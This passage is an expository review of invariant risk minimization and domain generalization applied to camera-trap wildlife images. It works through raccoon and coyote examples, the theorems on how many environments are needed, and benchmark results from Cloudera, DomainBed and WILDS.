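Camera traps supply plenty of unlabelled pictures from each new site. *Context R-CNN* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that uses them. The detector first proposes boxes that may contain an animal. It then compares each box with stored features from up to a month of other pictures from the same camera, and adds a weighted average of the most relevant ones to the box's features before identifying the species.

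They tested it on pictures from cameras that weren't in the training data, using mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding animals and naming them correctly. On Snapshot Serengeti, a detector that processes one picture at a time scored 37.9, and theirs scored 55.9. On Caltech Camera Traps, a collection from the American Southwest, the score rose from 56.8 to 76.3.

Little of this gain comes from a link between habitat and species. In the Serengeti, the detector scored 50.3 with a memory of only one minute. The other pictures from that minute are largely from the same burst, so they often show the same animal more clearly. Extending the memory to a month raised the score to 55.6. Part of that increase came from pictures of empty scenery, since the score fell to 53.9 when the memory held only pictures with animals. The detector could learn from the empty pictures that a rock or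 bush that never moves isn't an animal.

Context R-CNN therefore supports using information specific to a camera, but it doesn't show that savanna helps identify a leopard. It also fits part of the invariance view, because comparing a picture with others from the same camera still worked at new sites with different scenery.

The memory can also spread a mistake from one picture to others at the same camera. Beery and colleagues examined the detector's 100 most confident detections in Serengeti pictures that people had labelled empty. In 97, the detector had found an animal the annotators had missed. The other three all showed the same tree, which it had labelled a giraffe.

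## How many environments it takes to tell a cause from a correlate

A program can measure whether a feature predicts the species equally well at every camera in its training data. Inferring causation from this invariance also requires the feature to predict equally well at cameras that haven't been installed yet. Whether it does depends on how the training cameras differ from one another. The raccoons that Cloudera Fast Forward Labs saw only at night are a simple example.

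### Raccoons that appear only at night

Raccoons made up 32% of the images at both of Cloudera's training cameras (276 of 858 at one and 241 of 753 at the other). Suppose that, along with all the raccoon images, 30% of the coyote images at each camera were taken at night. Then every 100 images include 32 of raccoons at night and about 20 of coyotes at night, so a night image shows a raccoon with probability 0.61 at either camera, and a daytime image never does. Darkness is therefore predictively invariant across the two cameras, and a method that looks only for invariance has no basis for rejecting it.

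The table shows what happens if the second camera is different.

| Second camera | Night raccoons per 100 images | Night coyotes per 100 images | Probability that a night image shows a raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of coyote images from the night | 32 | 20.4 | 0.61 |
| 60% of coyote images from the night | 32 | 40.8 | 0.44 |
| 30% of coyote images from the night, 10% of raccoon images from the day | 28.8 | 20.4 | 0.59 |
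| All coyote images from the night | 32 | 68 | 0.32 |

With 60%, the figure is 0.44 at one camera and 0.61 at the other, so darkness fails the test. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs wanted pictures of raccoons in daylight, but a few of those would barely change the figure for night images. More night images of coyotes would show sooner that darkness fails the test.

The last row is close to an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, who count even a world in which somebody switches off the Sun as a possible environment. Darkness would then carry no information, since 0.32 is the share of raccoons. Their full set of environments contains every intervention that leaves the average of the target, given its direct causes, unchanged and keeps its noise within bounds. They state that a predictor is invariant across that whole set if and only if it uses just the direct causes. So invariance and causation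 coincide if one can compare all possible environments, but training data contain only a few.

Adding cameras like the first two doesn't help. A hundred cameras with equally nocturnal coyotes would all give 0.61, and more pictures from each would only make that estimate more precise. Small differences are also easy to miss. With as many images as Cloudera had, about 40% of the coyote images at the second camera would have to be taken at night for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Even that figure assumes that the photographs are independent, and photographs from the same camera are not.

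A different mix of species at the new camera is also not enough. Raccoons made up 72% of the images at Cloudera's test camera. If 30% of the coyote images there were taken at night, a night image would show a raccoon with a probability of 0.90, so darkness would fail the test. But the tail marking from the earlier example would fail too, because the probability that an image with the marking shows a raccoon rises from 0.81 to 0.96. To separate the two, a camera has to change the association between darkness and the animals without changing how common each animal is.

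### What the IRM theorem requires

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem, for linear models only, about when invariance across the training environments extends to all environments. The target is Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ is the stable features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second group of features, Z₂, can be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way, and these correlations can change between environments. The program receives only d numbers that mix Z₁ and Z₂, from which some linear formula could recover Z₁.

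The representation is also linear. Its *rank*, r, is the number of independent combinations of the d inputs that it keeps. According to the theorem, a predictor is invariant across all environments if it is invariant across more than d − r + d/r training environments and these are in "general position".

General position is a requirement that the environments differ in enough ways, and the proof shows why it matters:

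1. Take any predictor other than the one based on Z₁ alone. In each environment, its errors are correlated with some combination of the inputs.
2. The predictor counts as the best one available on top of the representation only if the representation has discarded that combination. Otherwise, it could use the correlation to improve.
3. A representation of rank r discards d − r dimensions.
4. In general position, the error correlations from the different environments point in more than d − r independent directions, whichever wrong predictor one started with. They can't all fit into what the representation discards, so the wrong predictor fails in at least one environment.

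Environments A and B in the earlier ICP example are not in general position, because regressing on both the cause and the effect leaves no correlated errors in either environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that failures of general position have "measure zero", meaning that environments with randomly drawn correlations would almost never fail the condition. But the correlations at different cameras aren't drawn at random. Two cameras in the same valley may photograph coyotes with the same habits for the same reason, which is the coincidence the theorem treats as negligible. Environments that come close to failing general position still satisfy it, but it could take an enormous number of pictures to detect that they do.

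The theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues can require a very large number of environments. With 10 inputs, it requires more than 7 for a representation of rank 5 and more than 19 for one of rank 1. If the inputs were the 50,176 pixels of a small grey photograph and the representation had rank 100, it would require more than 50,000. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their own results support that description. In their experiment with ten causes and ten effects, IRM did better than the other methods tested with only three environments, although the theorem requires more than 12 at rank 10.

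"Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al., 2019) has no theorem for neural networks, which aren't linear. Arjovsky and his coauthors hoped to show that each environment rules out some of the remaining solutions, as in the linear case, but they couldn't find a nonlinear version of general position that they could prove almost always holds.

### One camera more than the number of background features

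Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, count the hidden features behind an image instead of its pixels. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Each label produces invariant features, whose averages are the same in every environment, and dₑ environmental features, whose averages and spread depend on the environment. An image is a function of all these features, and one could in principle recover them from the image. The data are unlimited, so any failure is due to the method and not to a small sample.

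If the image is a linear function of the features, there is a sharp threshold at dₑ environments. With more than dₑ, barring special coincidences, every useful solution that IRM allows relies only on invariant features. With dₑ or fewer, if the environments' averages are linearly independent, IRM allows a solution that uses environmental features and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. Because IRM selects the allowed solution with the lowest error, it then selects one that uses environmental features.

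Background features can pass the test together when none would pass alone. Suppose, for example, that raccoons and coyotes are equally common, and that a program measures leaf cover, darkness and a feature of the animal. For each species at each camera, the measurements vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The animal feature averages +1 for raccoons at every camera, and the table gives the raccoon averages for leaf cover and darkness. Each coyote average is the corresponding raccoon average with the opposite sign.

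| Average for raccoons | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf cover | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Darkness | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Leaf cover plus darkness | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Leaf cover and darkness each have a different relationship to the species at camera 1 than at camera 2, but their sum has exactly the same relationship at both. The sum alone identifies 92% of the animals at these cameras, compared with 84% for the animal feature. Using the sum and the animal feature together identifies 96%, so IRM would select that combination over the animal feature alone. At a new camera where leaf cover and darkness are associated with coyotes to the same degree, the sum would be right 8% of the time and the combination 28%.

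With camera 3 included, the sum of the two background features is no longer stable, and neither is any other weighting of them. The theorem requires one more camera than there are background features, which here means three. A third camera where both features averaged 1 would not have helped, because their sum would still average 2.

This threshold is lower than the one in the IRM theorem, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also show what goes wrong below it. The coloured digits meet the threshold, with one background feature and two training environments. Nobody knows how many background features a wildlife photograph has. If it had 505, the number in Gao and colleagues' simulation, the threshold would be 506 cameras, and iWildCam has 243 for training. The threshold is the same whether the label causes the invariant features or the features cause the label, because Rosenfeld and colleagues' model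 fits both cases equally well.

One proposed repair, from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), combines invariance with an *information bottleneck*, the idea that a representation should retain as little information about its input as the task allows. This may not help in the example, because the animal feature is right only 84% of the time, so keeping the background improves accuracy in training. If the animal feature were always right, leaf cover and darkness would add information without adding accuracy, and the limit would favour dropping them. The limit also gives no basis for choosing between animal and background if each identifies the species perfectly at every training camera.

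### Stable only at the training cameras

Rosenfeld and colleagues have a harsher result for nonlinear networks. They construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like an ordinary classifier elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around each training environment's average in the space of environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all its images.
2. For an image inside one of the balls, use only the invariant features.
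3. For any other image, use all the features, weighted as ordinary training would weight them.

This network relies on scenery only at camera sites outside its training set. The share of training images that fall outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. With 500 such features and fairly large balls, it is at most about one in six million. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of that share, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the problem. At a new camera whose scenery differs enough from that of all the training cameras, almost every image falls outside the balls. If the background correlations are also strongly reversed there, the network is wrong on more than about 97% of images.

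This proves that such a predictor exists and incurs almost no IRM penalty. It does not show that training would find it, and a network would have to learn an odd rule to behave this way. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. Camera traps meet that condition, but the coloured digits don't.

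Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage in this setting. If the training environments nearly cover the range of possible ones, ordinary training should do well too, and if they don't, IRM gives no protection. That conclusion seems too strong in general, because on the coloured digits ordinary training failed and IRM mostly succeeded with only two training environments, neither of which resembled the test environment. But their argument is a serious objection to relying on IRM at a new camera, where the background may be unlike anything in the training data.

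### A predictor that passes in every environment

Adding environments doesn't always help, even when they differ in the right way, because the version of IRM that people train uses a weaker test of invariance than the definition does. Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether some predictors that aren't invariant could pass that test and also have low enough error for training to select them. Kamath and colleagues answered yes, using a problem with only two inputs.

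The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, like the shape of a digit, matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The other, like the digit's colour, matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Unlike in Colored MNIST, shape predicts the label better than colour even in training. A predictor outputs a number that estimates the average label, and its error is half the squared difference between that number and the true label.

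The table compares three predictors. The estimates are for an image whose shape indicates +1, and the signs are reversed for −1. A predictor passes the "scaling test", the looser check behind IRMv1's penalty, if multiplying all its outputs by the same number wouldn't reduce the error in any training environment.

| Predictor | Estimate if colour agrees with shape | Estimate if colour disagrees | Error, training 1 | Error, training 2 | Error, test |
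|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, scaling test only | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(For ordinary training in the test environment, Kamath and colleagues print 0.28, but their own estimates give 0.30.)

The full definition selects shape alone. The scaling test selects a predictor that relies on colour even more than the one from ordinary training, and that has the largest error in the test environment. This predictor passes the scaling test because two mistakes cancel, as they did for the tail marking. When colour and shape agree, the correct average label is 0.946 in one training environment and 0.929 in the other, so its estimate of 0.956 is too high in both. When they disagree, the correct averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so its estimate of 0.294 is too low in both.

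This cancellation holds however often colour matches the label. Both sides of the equation that the scaling test checks are linear in that frequency, so if they are equal at two frequencies, they are equal at all of them. The predictor therefore passes the scaling test in the test environment too. Adding that environment to training would make IRM select shape alone, but only because the colour-dependent predictor has such a large error there.

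All three predictors give the same answers, though, because they all follow shape when the clues conflict. Each is right 90% of the time in the test environment, and only their confidence differs. This failure would do no harm to a biologist who just wants a species name for each picture. It would matter more if she used the confidence to decide which pictures to check by hand.

Kamath and colleagues identify two further problems that more environments may not solve. An invariant predictor's error can vary between environments, so the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training may not be the best elsewhere. A predictor that is invariant in the whole population may also not look invariant in a sample. The tail marking might by chance indicate a raccoon 80% of the time in one camera's images and 82% in another's, and a strict test would reject it.

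### How different the cameras have to be

The number of environments is only a rough measure of what these theorems need, since one unusual camera can reveal more than ten similar ones. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much environments differ. They study linear models with bell-shaped noise, in which k of the d feature dimensions are invariant.

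Their *separation*, γ (gamma), measures how much the background features shift between environments once the invariant features are known. For each background feature, they find the difference between its highest and lowest expected values across environments. γ is the largest such difference, averaged over the values that the invariant features can take (as a root mean square). For cameras 1 and 2 in the table of leaf cover and darkness, it would be about 0.74. Each species' averages differ by 1 between those cameras, but the expected values differ by less because the animal feature doesn't determine which species is in the picture.

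That example also shows why γ isn't enough. Leaf cover and darkness both differ between cameras 1 and 2, but their sum doesn't. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the differences between every pair of environments. It measures how much the environments vary in the direction in which they vary least. It is 0 for cameras 1 and 2, because the sum is the same for both, and adding camera 3 raises it to 1.

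If every background direction varies, the invariant features are identifiable except in special cases where the differences cancel. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of background dimensions, which matches the threshold from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Fewer can be enough if the background varies in a simpler, structured way. If the background features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, no amount of data will identify the invariant ones. Darkness was such a background feature when 30% of each camera's coyote images were taken at night.

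Between these extremes, the number of images needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Well below that number, every method makes large errors in the worst case. Above it, some method can bring the error down steadily. The formula assumes that the least varied direction keeps pace with γ, and it leaves out a constant, so it can't say whether a project needs a thousand images or a million. But it does give the exchange rate. Doubling γ cuts the number of images by a factor of four, while doubling the number of cameras without raising γ leaves the total unchanged and merely spreads it over more sites.

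In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, the researchers measured what share of the features a method chose was invariant. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased that share from 20%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%. Raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The two changes started from different conditions, so they don't show whether γ or sample size has the larger effect, but the simulations do support the claim that a method can do no better than chance when there is too little variation.

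The results on images are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on coloured digits and varied how much the link between colour and label differed between the training environments. IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 61% with no difference to 84% with a large one, but ordinary training improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM was also seven points ahead when the environments didn't differ, and invariance can't explain that lead. On photographs of birds against different backgrounds, and of faces with different hair colours, the "high diversity" condition removed the misleading correlation instead of making it vary, so those results show only that a classifier does better without a misleading clue.

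For people collecting data, Zhou and colleagues suggest the following procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network and take the features that it computes just before its final prediction.
2. In each environment, calculate how strongly each feature is correlated with the label, and find the range of those correlations across environments.
3. If the median range is small, collect data from more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones.
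4. If it is large, use the formula as a rough guide to whether there are enough images, and if there aren't, collect more or reduce the number of features.

In the night example, the correlation between darkness and raccoons is 0.65 at a camera where 30% of coyote images are taken at night and 0.42 where 60% are, a range of 0.23. At two cameras where the animals have the same habits, the range is zero. But the tail marking also has a range of zero at those cameras, as a good animal feature should. A small median can therefore mean either that the cameras are too similar to expose the background as a correlate, or that the network has already learned the animal's own features. When the researchers trained IRM on coloured digits, the measure fell from 0.040 to 0.011 as accuracy improved, which they took as a sign that the network was suppressing colour. Biologists would still have to check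 what else differs between their cameras.

The paper's title refers to a separate result about computing time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which a moderate amount of data is enough to identify the one invariant direction, but only through an exhaustive search whose running time grows exponentially. Any fast method for these problems would also solve another problem they assume is hard, finding a few relevant features among many. The construction needs only two environments. Comparing them easily reveals the misleading feature, so the difficulty lies in finding anything else that predicts the label, not in telling a cause from a correlate. Good data may therefore not be enough, though the researchers say their result concerns worst cases and not typical datasets.

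### Why dividing the data differently may not help

Randomly dividing the pictures already in the archive avoids the expense of installing more cameras, but it does not create useful new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so every feature that predicts the label looks equally stable, apart from chance differences.

Dividing the pictures by a recorded variable creates differences between environments, but they may be the wrong differences. Suppose someone worried about darkness splits the pictures from Cloudera's first camera into daytime and night-time environments, again with 30% of coyote images from the night. The tail marking is visible in 90% of raccoon images and 10% of coyote images, both day and night.

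| Feature | Probability of raccoon, day | Probability of raccoon, night |
|---|---|---|
| Tail marking visible | 0 | 0.93 |
| Tail marking not visible | 0 | 0.15 |
| Dark scene | no such images | 0.61 |
| Bright scene | 0 | no such images |

The marking now fails the invariance test badly, because all the daytime animals are coyotes and any marking visible in daytime is a false alarm. Darkness passes because the definition of invariance compares environments only at feature values they share, and these two share no value of darkness. The split was meant to expose darkness as a correlate, but it has made darkness look invariant and the animal feature look unreliable.

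A feature stays invariant under a split only if, once the feature is known, the variable used for splitting gives no further information about the label. The hour fails this condition for the tail marking, since an animal with a visible marking is far more likely to be a raccoon at night than by day. The hour would meet the condition for a set of animal features that fully determined the species. Splitting by season could work even for the marking if coyotes became more nocturnal in summer while the share of raccoons stayed the same. The relationship between darkness and species would then change with the season, while the relationship between the marking and species would stay the same.

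Someone choosing a split therefore needs to know something about the animals beforehand and have the right records. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs note that datasets seldom come with detailed information about how they were collected, so the variable that would make a good split may be missing. If every raccoon in an archive appears at night, no split will produce a picture of one in daylight.

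## What happened when invariance was tested on wildlife images

In 2020, Cloudera Fast Forward Labs tested whether invariant risk minimization (IRM), which had worked on the coloured digits, would also work on photographs in which nobody had planted a misleading clue. They picked three cameras and two species at random from Caltech Camera Traps, a collection of 292,732 images from 143 locations. They trained on images from two of the cameras and tested on images from the third. The theorems require far more than two training cameras.

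### Coyotes and raccoons at a third camera

The classifier had to tell coyotes from raccoons. Some pictures were dark or blurred, and others showed only a foot. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs had some success with the unsorted images but eventually picked out by hand the 2,133 that clearly showed one of the two animals.

| | Training camera 1 | Training camera 2 | Test camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote images | 582 | 512 | 144 |
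| Raccoon images | 276 | 241 | 378 |
| Accuracy of always answering "coyote" | 68% | 68% | 28% |
| Accuracy of always answering "raccoon" | 32% | 32% | 72% |

The researchers started from ResNet18, a fairly small network already trained on ImageNet, and froze its features. They trained only the last layer, which weighs the features to produce a probability, on the wildlife pictures. The ordinary classifier and the IRM classifier trained identically for 40 epochs, or passes through the training images. The researchers then added the IRM penalty to the IRM classifier and continued training both until epoch 120.

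*Scene*, a website that accompanies Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' report, gives the accuracy at the test camera as 79% for IRM and 36% for ordinary training. At the training cameras, IRM was only about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary training. The researchers attribute the failure of ordinary training to spurious correlations and say the result suggests that IRM made the classifier more accurate across environments.

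### How much the species mix could explain

Always answering "raccoon" would have scored 72% at the test camera. IRM scored 79%, a lead of about 34 images out of 522. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs instead compared their classifiers with always answering "coyote", because coyotes were more common in training. That rule scores only 28% at the test camera, so the comparison makes IRM's result look more impressive than it is.

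The missing information is each species' *recall*, the share of its images that the classifier labels correctly. An accuracy of 79% means about 412 correct images. IRM could have reached that figure by recognising every coyote and 71% of the raccoons, which would be a good result, or by recognising every raccoon and only 24% of the coyotes, which is close to always answering "raccoon". For ordinary training, 36% means about 188 correct images, so its recall for raccoons was between 12% and 50%.

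IRM therefore recognised more raccoons than ordinary training did, but possibly because it answered "raccoon" more often. A classifier gives each picture a score, and a cut-off turns the score into an answer. For example, one cut-off might correctly identify 95% of the coyotes and 14% of the raccoons, for an accuracy of 36%. With the same scores, a different cut-off might identify 60% of the coyotes and 86% of the raccoons, which raises the accuracy to 79% even though the classifier has learned nothing new about either animal.

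Measuring recall at several cut-offs would show whether this happened. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs discuss only overall accuracy in their text, but their website shows both classifiers' answers for every image, so a reader could calculate each one's recall by hand at the cut-off they used.

The species mix almost reversed between training and testing, which is the label shift that poses a problem under the anticausal account. IRM couldn't have learned to handle this shift by comparing the two training cameras, because raccoons made up 32% of the images at both. A classifier that relied on a ratio of two coyotes to every raccoon therefore incurred no penalty.

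The equal mix also undermines the usual explanation of why ordinary training fails. A fixed landmark such as a fallen tree reveals which camera took the picture, but here knowing the camera barely helped to predict the species, because both cameras had practically the same mix. Ordinary training may instead have relied on something that varied within each camera, such as light or the spot where each species usually walked. Or the frozen features may have responded unpredictably to scenery that was absent from training.

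A model trained with IRM could have reached its score from darkness alone, without using the animals' appearance. If the test camera's raccoons also came only at night, and 34 of its 144 coyotes came by day, the rule "night means raccoon" would score 79%.

### What the test images helped to choose

Each published accuracy is the highest that the classifier reached at the test camera during the 120 epochs. Picking the best epoch this way requires labelled images from the test camera, which a biologist who has just installed a camera doesn't have. But it doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, because IRM reached its best score at epoch 120, and by then the accuracy of ordinary training had fallen only slightly, from 36% to 33%.

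The timing of the penalty is a greater concern. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs found that IRM worked best when they added the penalty after ordinary training had peaked, and IRM's accuracy at the test camera peaked at epoch 40. If they also used the test camera to judge what "worked best", then the 79% partly results from fitting the training schedule to that camera. Testing on a second unseen camera, left untouched until the end, would have shown how much of the gain remained.

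The experiment also used a frozen network, which can't build its own variables, the part of IRM that makes it suitable for images. The researchers acknowledge that this left little capacity for learning features. Freezing the network does make the linear theorem from the original IRM paper roughly applicable. ResNet18 passes 512 features to its last layer, which combines them into one score, so the theorem would require more than 1,023 cameras. The theorem concerns regression and is pessimistic, but the experiment's two cameras are far fewer than that.

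### Which parts of the picture mattered

Accuracy alone can't show whether a classifier uses the animal, so the researchers also examined individual pictures with LIME, a technique for estimating which regions of an image influence a prediction. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. One coyote picture had 34 patches.
2. Make many copies of the image with different patches masked. The researchers made 1,000.
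3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and highlight the patches with the largest positive weights.

For that coyote picture, the IRM classifier gave "coyote" a probability of 98%. One of its 12 highest-ranked patches covered the coyote's whole body, while most of the others covered foliage or ground. The ordinary classifier's 12 highest-ranked patches covered mainly the surroundings and none of the coyote's body.

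This is the pattern one would hope for, but 12 patches out of 34 is a large selection, and a patch picked at random would be among them 35% of the time. In another picture the researchers show, the highlighted patches for both classifiers mostly covered terrain or foliage. LIME's regression also matched the IRM classifier poorly there, predicting a probability of about 53% when the classifier's output was 72%.

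Cloudera Fast Forward Labs found no consistent pattern in the regions LIME highlighted across the whole collection. They say that neither classifier may have isolated the animal, that LIME may have been unable to show what the classifiers relied on, or both. The only direct evidence they collected about animal features is therefore inconclusive. Their accuracy figures could be explained by IRM learning to recognise raccoons, but equally by a shift in the cut-off or reliance on darkness.

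### Four cameras and three ways to choose a model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped write the original IRM paper, ran a much more controlled comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They tested nine training methods on seven image datasets. *Domain generalization* is the study of how to train a classifier on several environments so that it works in a new one. Their test suite, DomainBed, includes Terra Incognita, a set of photographs from four of the cameras in the 2018 camera-trap collection. They trained on three cameras and tested on the fourth, using each camera as the test camera in turn.

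Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the weight of the IRM penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They drew 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, then picked the best combination by three different rules:

- The *training-camera* rule picks the settings that do best on pictures held back from the training cameras.
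- The *left-out-camera* rule leaves out each training camera in turn and picks the settings that do best on the one left out.
- The *test-camera* rule picks the settings that do best on a sample of labelled pictures from the test camera. The researchers don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they ask anyone who uses it to say so.

They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy on Terra Incognita for ordinary training and four of the other methods. Group DRO gives more weight to environments where error is high, CORAL matches feature averages and correlations across environments, and C-DANN matches features across environments within each class.

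| Method | Training-camera rule | Left-out-camera rule | Test-camera rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| C-DANN | 47.6% | 40.6% | 51.0% |

IRM scored 0.7 points higher than ordinary training under the first rule, which is within the margin of error, and about two points lower under the others. C-DANN did no better, so switching to class-conditional invariance, as the anticausal account recommends, didn't help here either. Ordinary training improved by 5.5 points when it had access to labelled pictures from the test camera. No method beat ordinary training by that much under any of the three rules, which is a good reason to be wary of the Cloudera result.

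No method beat ordinary training by more than one point under any rule when accuracy was averaged over all seven collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ordinary training's strong performance to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (random crops and colour changes). They leave open the possibility that other methods could do better.

The ranking of methods on Terra Incognita isn't very stable. *SWAD* (2021) lists averages of 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for IRM on the same four cameras. IRM was ahead by 4.8 and 3.9 points at two of the cameras and behind by 2.3 and 0.7 at the others. At the camera where IRM led by 4.8 points, the uncertainty on the ordinary training score was 4.4 points. With only four locations, a lead of a point or two could easily depend on which cameras were included.

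### Two hundred and forty-three training cameras

If the trouble was too few cameras, iWildCam should have been a better test. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the differences between environments arose naturally. Its version of iWildCam has 243 cameras for training, 32 for choosing models and 48 for testing. The classifier chooses among 182 classes, and the main score is macro F1, which counts rare species as much as common ones. The results below are averages over three runs with ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18.

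| Method | Macro F1, seen cameras | Macro F1, unseen cameras | Accuracy, seen cameras | Accuracy, unseen cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6% | 72.7% |

IRM's macro F1 at the unseen cameras was less than half that of ordinary training. CORAL scored 1.8 points higher than ordinary training at those cameras but slightly lower at the 32 cameras used for choosing models. Koh and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improved on ordinary training.

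IRM also scored less than half as high as ordinary training at the cameras it had trained on, where the animals and the scenery were both familiar. The network had apparently failed to learn most of the species, so its result doesn't show that invariant features are bad for recognising animals. Its accuracy was almost the same at seen and unseen cameras, but this doesn't show that it succeeded either. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports that about half of the images in a nearly identical collection show no animal, so a classifier that always answered "empty" could score around 50% almost anywhere.

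Koh and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software estimates the IRM penalty, and they call for further investigation. The penalty is the square of an average, and the usual estimate multiplies the averages from two separate batches of images. Suppose a camera has two pictures, one pulling the classifier's confidence up by 1 and the other pulling it down by 1. The true average is 0, so the penalty should be 0. But if each picture goes into a different batch, the estimate is 1 × (−1) = −1. Training could then lower its apparent error by strengthening these opposing pulls. Koh and colleagues also used the same settings for IRM as for ordinary training, which may also have hurt its performance.

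A deeper problem could be that different cameras photograph different species. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found that half of the cameras had fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none had more than 24. IRM compares how well a feature predicts the species at different cameras, and there is little to compare if one camera has photographed only deer and pigs and another only monkeys. Irie and colleagues suggest that this may be connected with the poor results of methods that use camera labels, but they didn't test it.

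They did rerun ordinary training, and found that small changes in procedure changed the scores as much as many new methods do. Checking the classifier every 1,000 training steps instead of once per epoch raised its macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3 at the 32 cameras used to choose models. Scores at those cameras also didn't reliably predict scores at the test cameras. One version of the classifier was 2.5 points more accurate than another from the same training runs at the cameras used to choose models (66.6% against 64.1%), but 0.4 points less accurate at the test cameras.

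The choice of score also matters. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) presents Fish, a method that favours training steps on which different environments agree. On iWildCam, Fish scored about 1% higher than ordinary training on accuracy but about 1% lower on macro F1, which suggests that it did worse on rare species.

### A task where camera labels helped

Some evidence from iWildCam does favour using the environments. In *Env-Aware Anomaly Detection* (2022), Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues adapted the collection for anomaly detection, in which a program learns from normal examples and then must flag those that don't belong. Scenery can mislead such a program, which may flag every picture from a new camera because the background is unfamiliar.

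In tests on wildlife images, methods that used the environment labels did better than ordinary training. *Contrastive learning* trains a network to give certain pairs of images similar representations. A version that took the environment labels into account when generating the pairs improved on the ordinary baseline's score by 8.7%.

The result shows that camera labels can contain useful information on the same photographs where IRM failed. It supports the causal claim less strongly, because a program can become less sensitive to scenery without identifying the features that make an animal a raccoon, and it can flag an odd picture without naming a species.

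### How researchers regard these benchmarks now

Researchers still use both test suites. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls them foundational and credits DomainBed with showing that most earlier reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still tests on Terra Incognita. On PACS, which mixes photographs with artwork, it lists 81.1% for IRM, 83.8% for ordinary training, and 87.3% for the best newer method.

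The 2020 scores no longer show what classifiers can do. Gao and colleagues did much better on iWildCam's unseen cameras when they started from CLIP, a large pretrained network. Pretraining also makes training methods harder to compare. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem requires the test environment to be unseen but doesn't address pretrained weights.

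*Spawrious* (2023) raises a different objection, that the realistic collections in these suites don't deliberately correlate labels with environments in training and then break that correlation in testing. The coloured digits do, but the paper describes them as too simple to represent real backgrounds. If that's right, ordinary training may have done well on Terra Incognita and iWildCam because relying on the background didn't lower test accuracy enough.

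### When a test can expose reliance on the background

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) turns this objection into a criterion by deriving necessary and sufficient conditions for a change of environment to reveal that a classifier relies on spurious features. One such condition, described in a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough compared with the noise.

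A small example shows why a slightly weaker correlation isn't enough. Suppose raccoons and coyotes are equally common, and a program measures one animal feature and one background feature. In training, each feature averages +1 for raccoons and −1 for coyotes, and varies independently around that average with a standard deviation of 1. One classifier uses only the animal feature, and the other adds the two features.

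| Background's link to the species at the new camera | Animal feature only | Animal and background |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as in training | 84% | 92% |
| Half as strong | 84% | 86% |
| Absent | 84% | 76% |
| Reversed | 84% | 50% |

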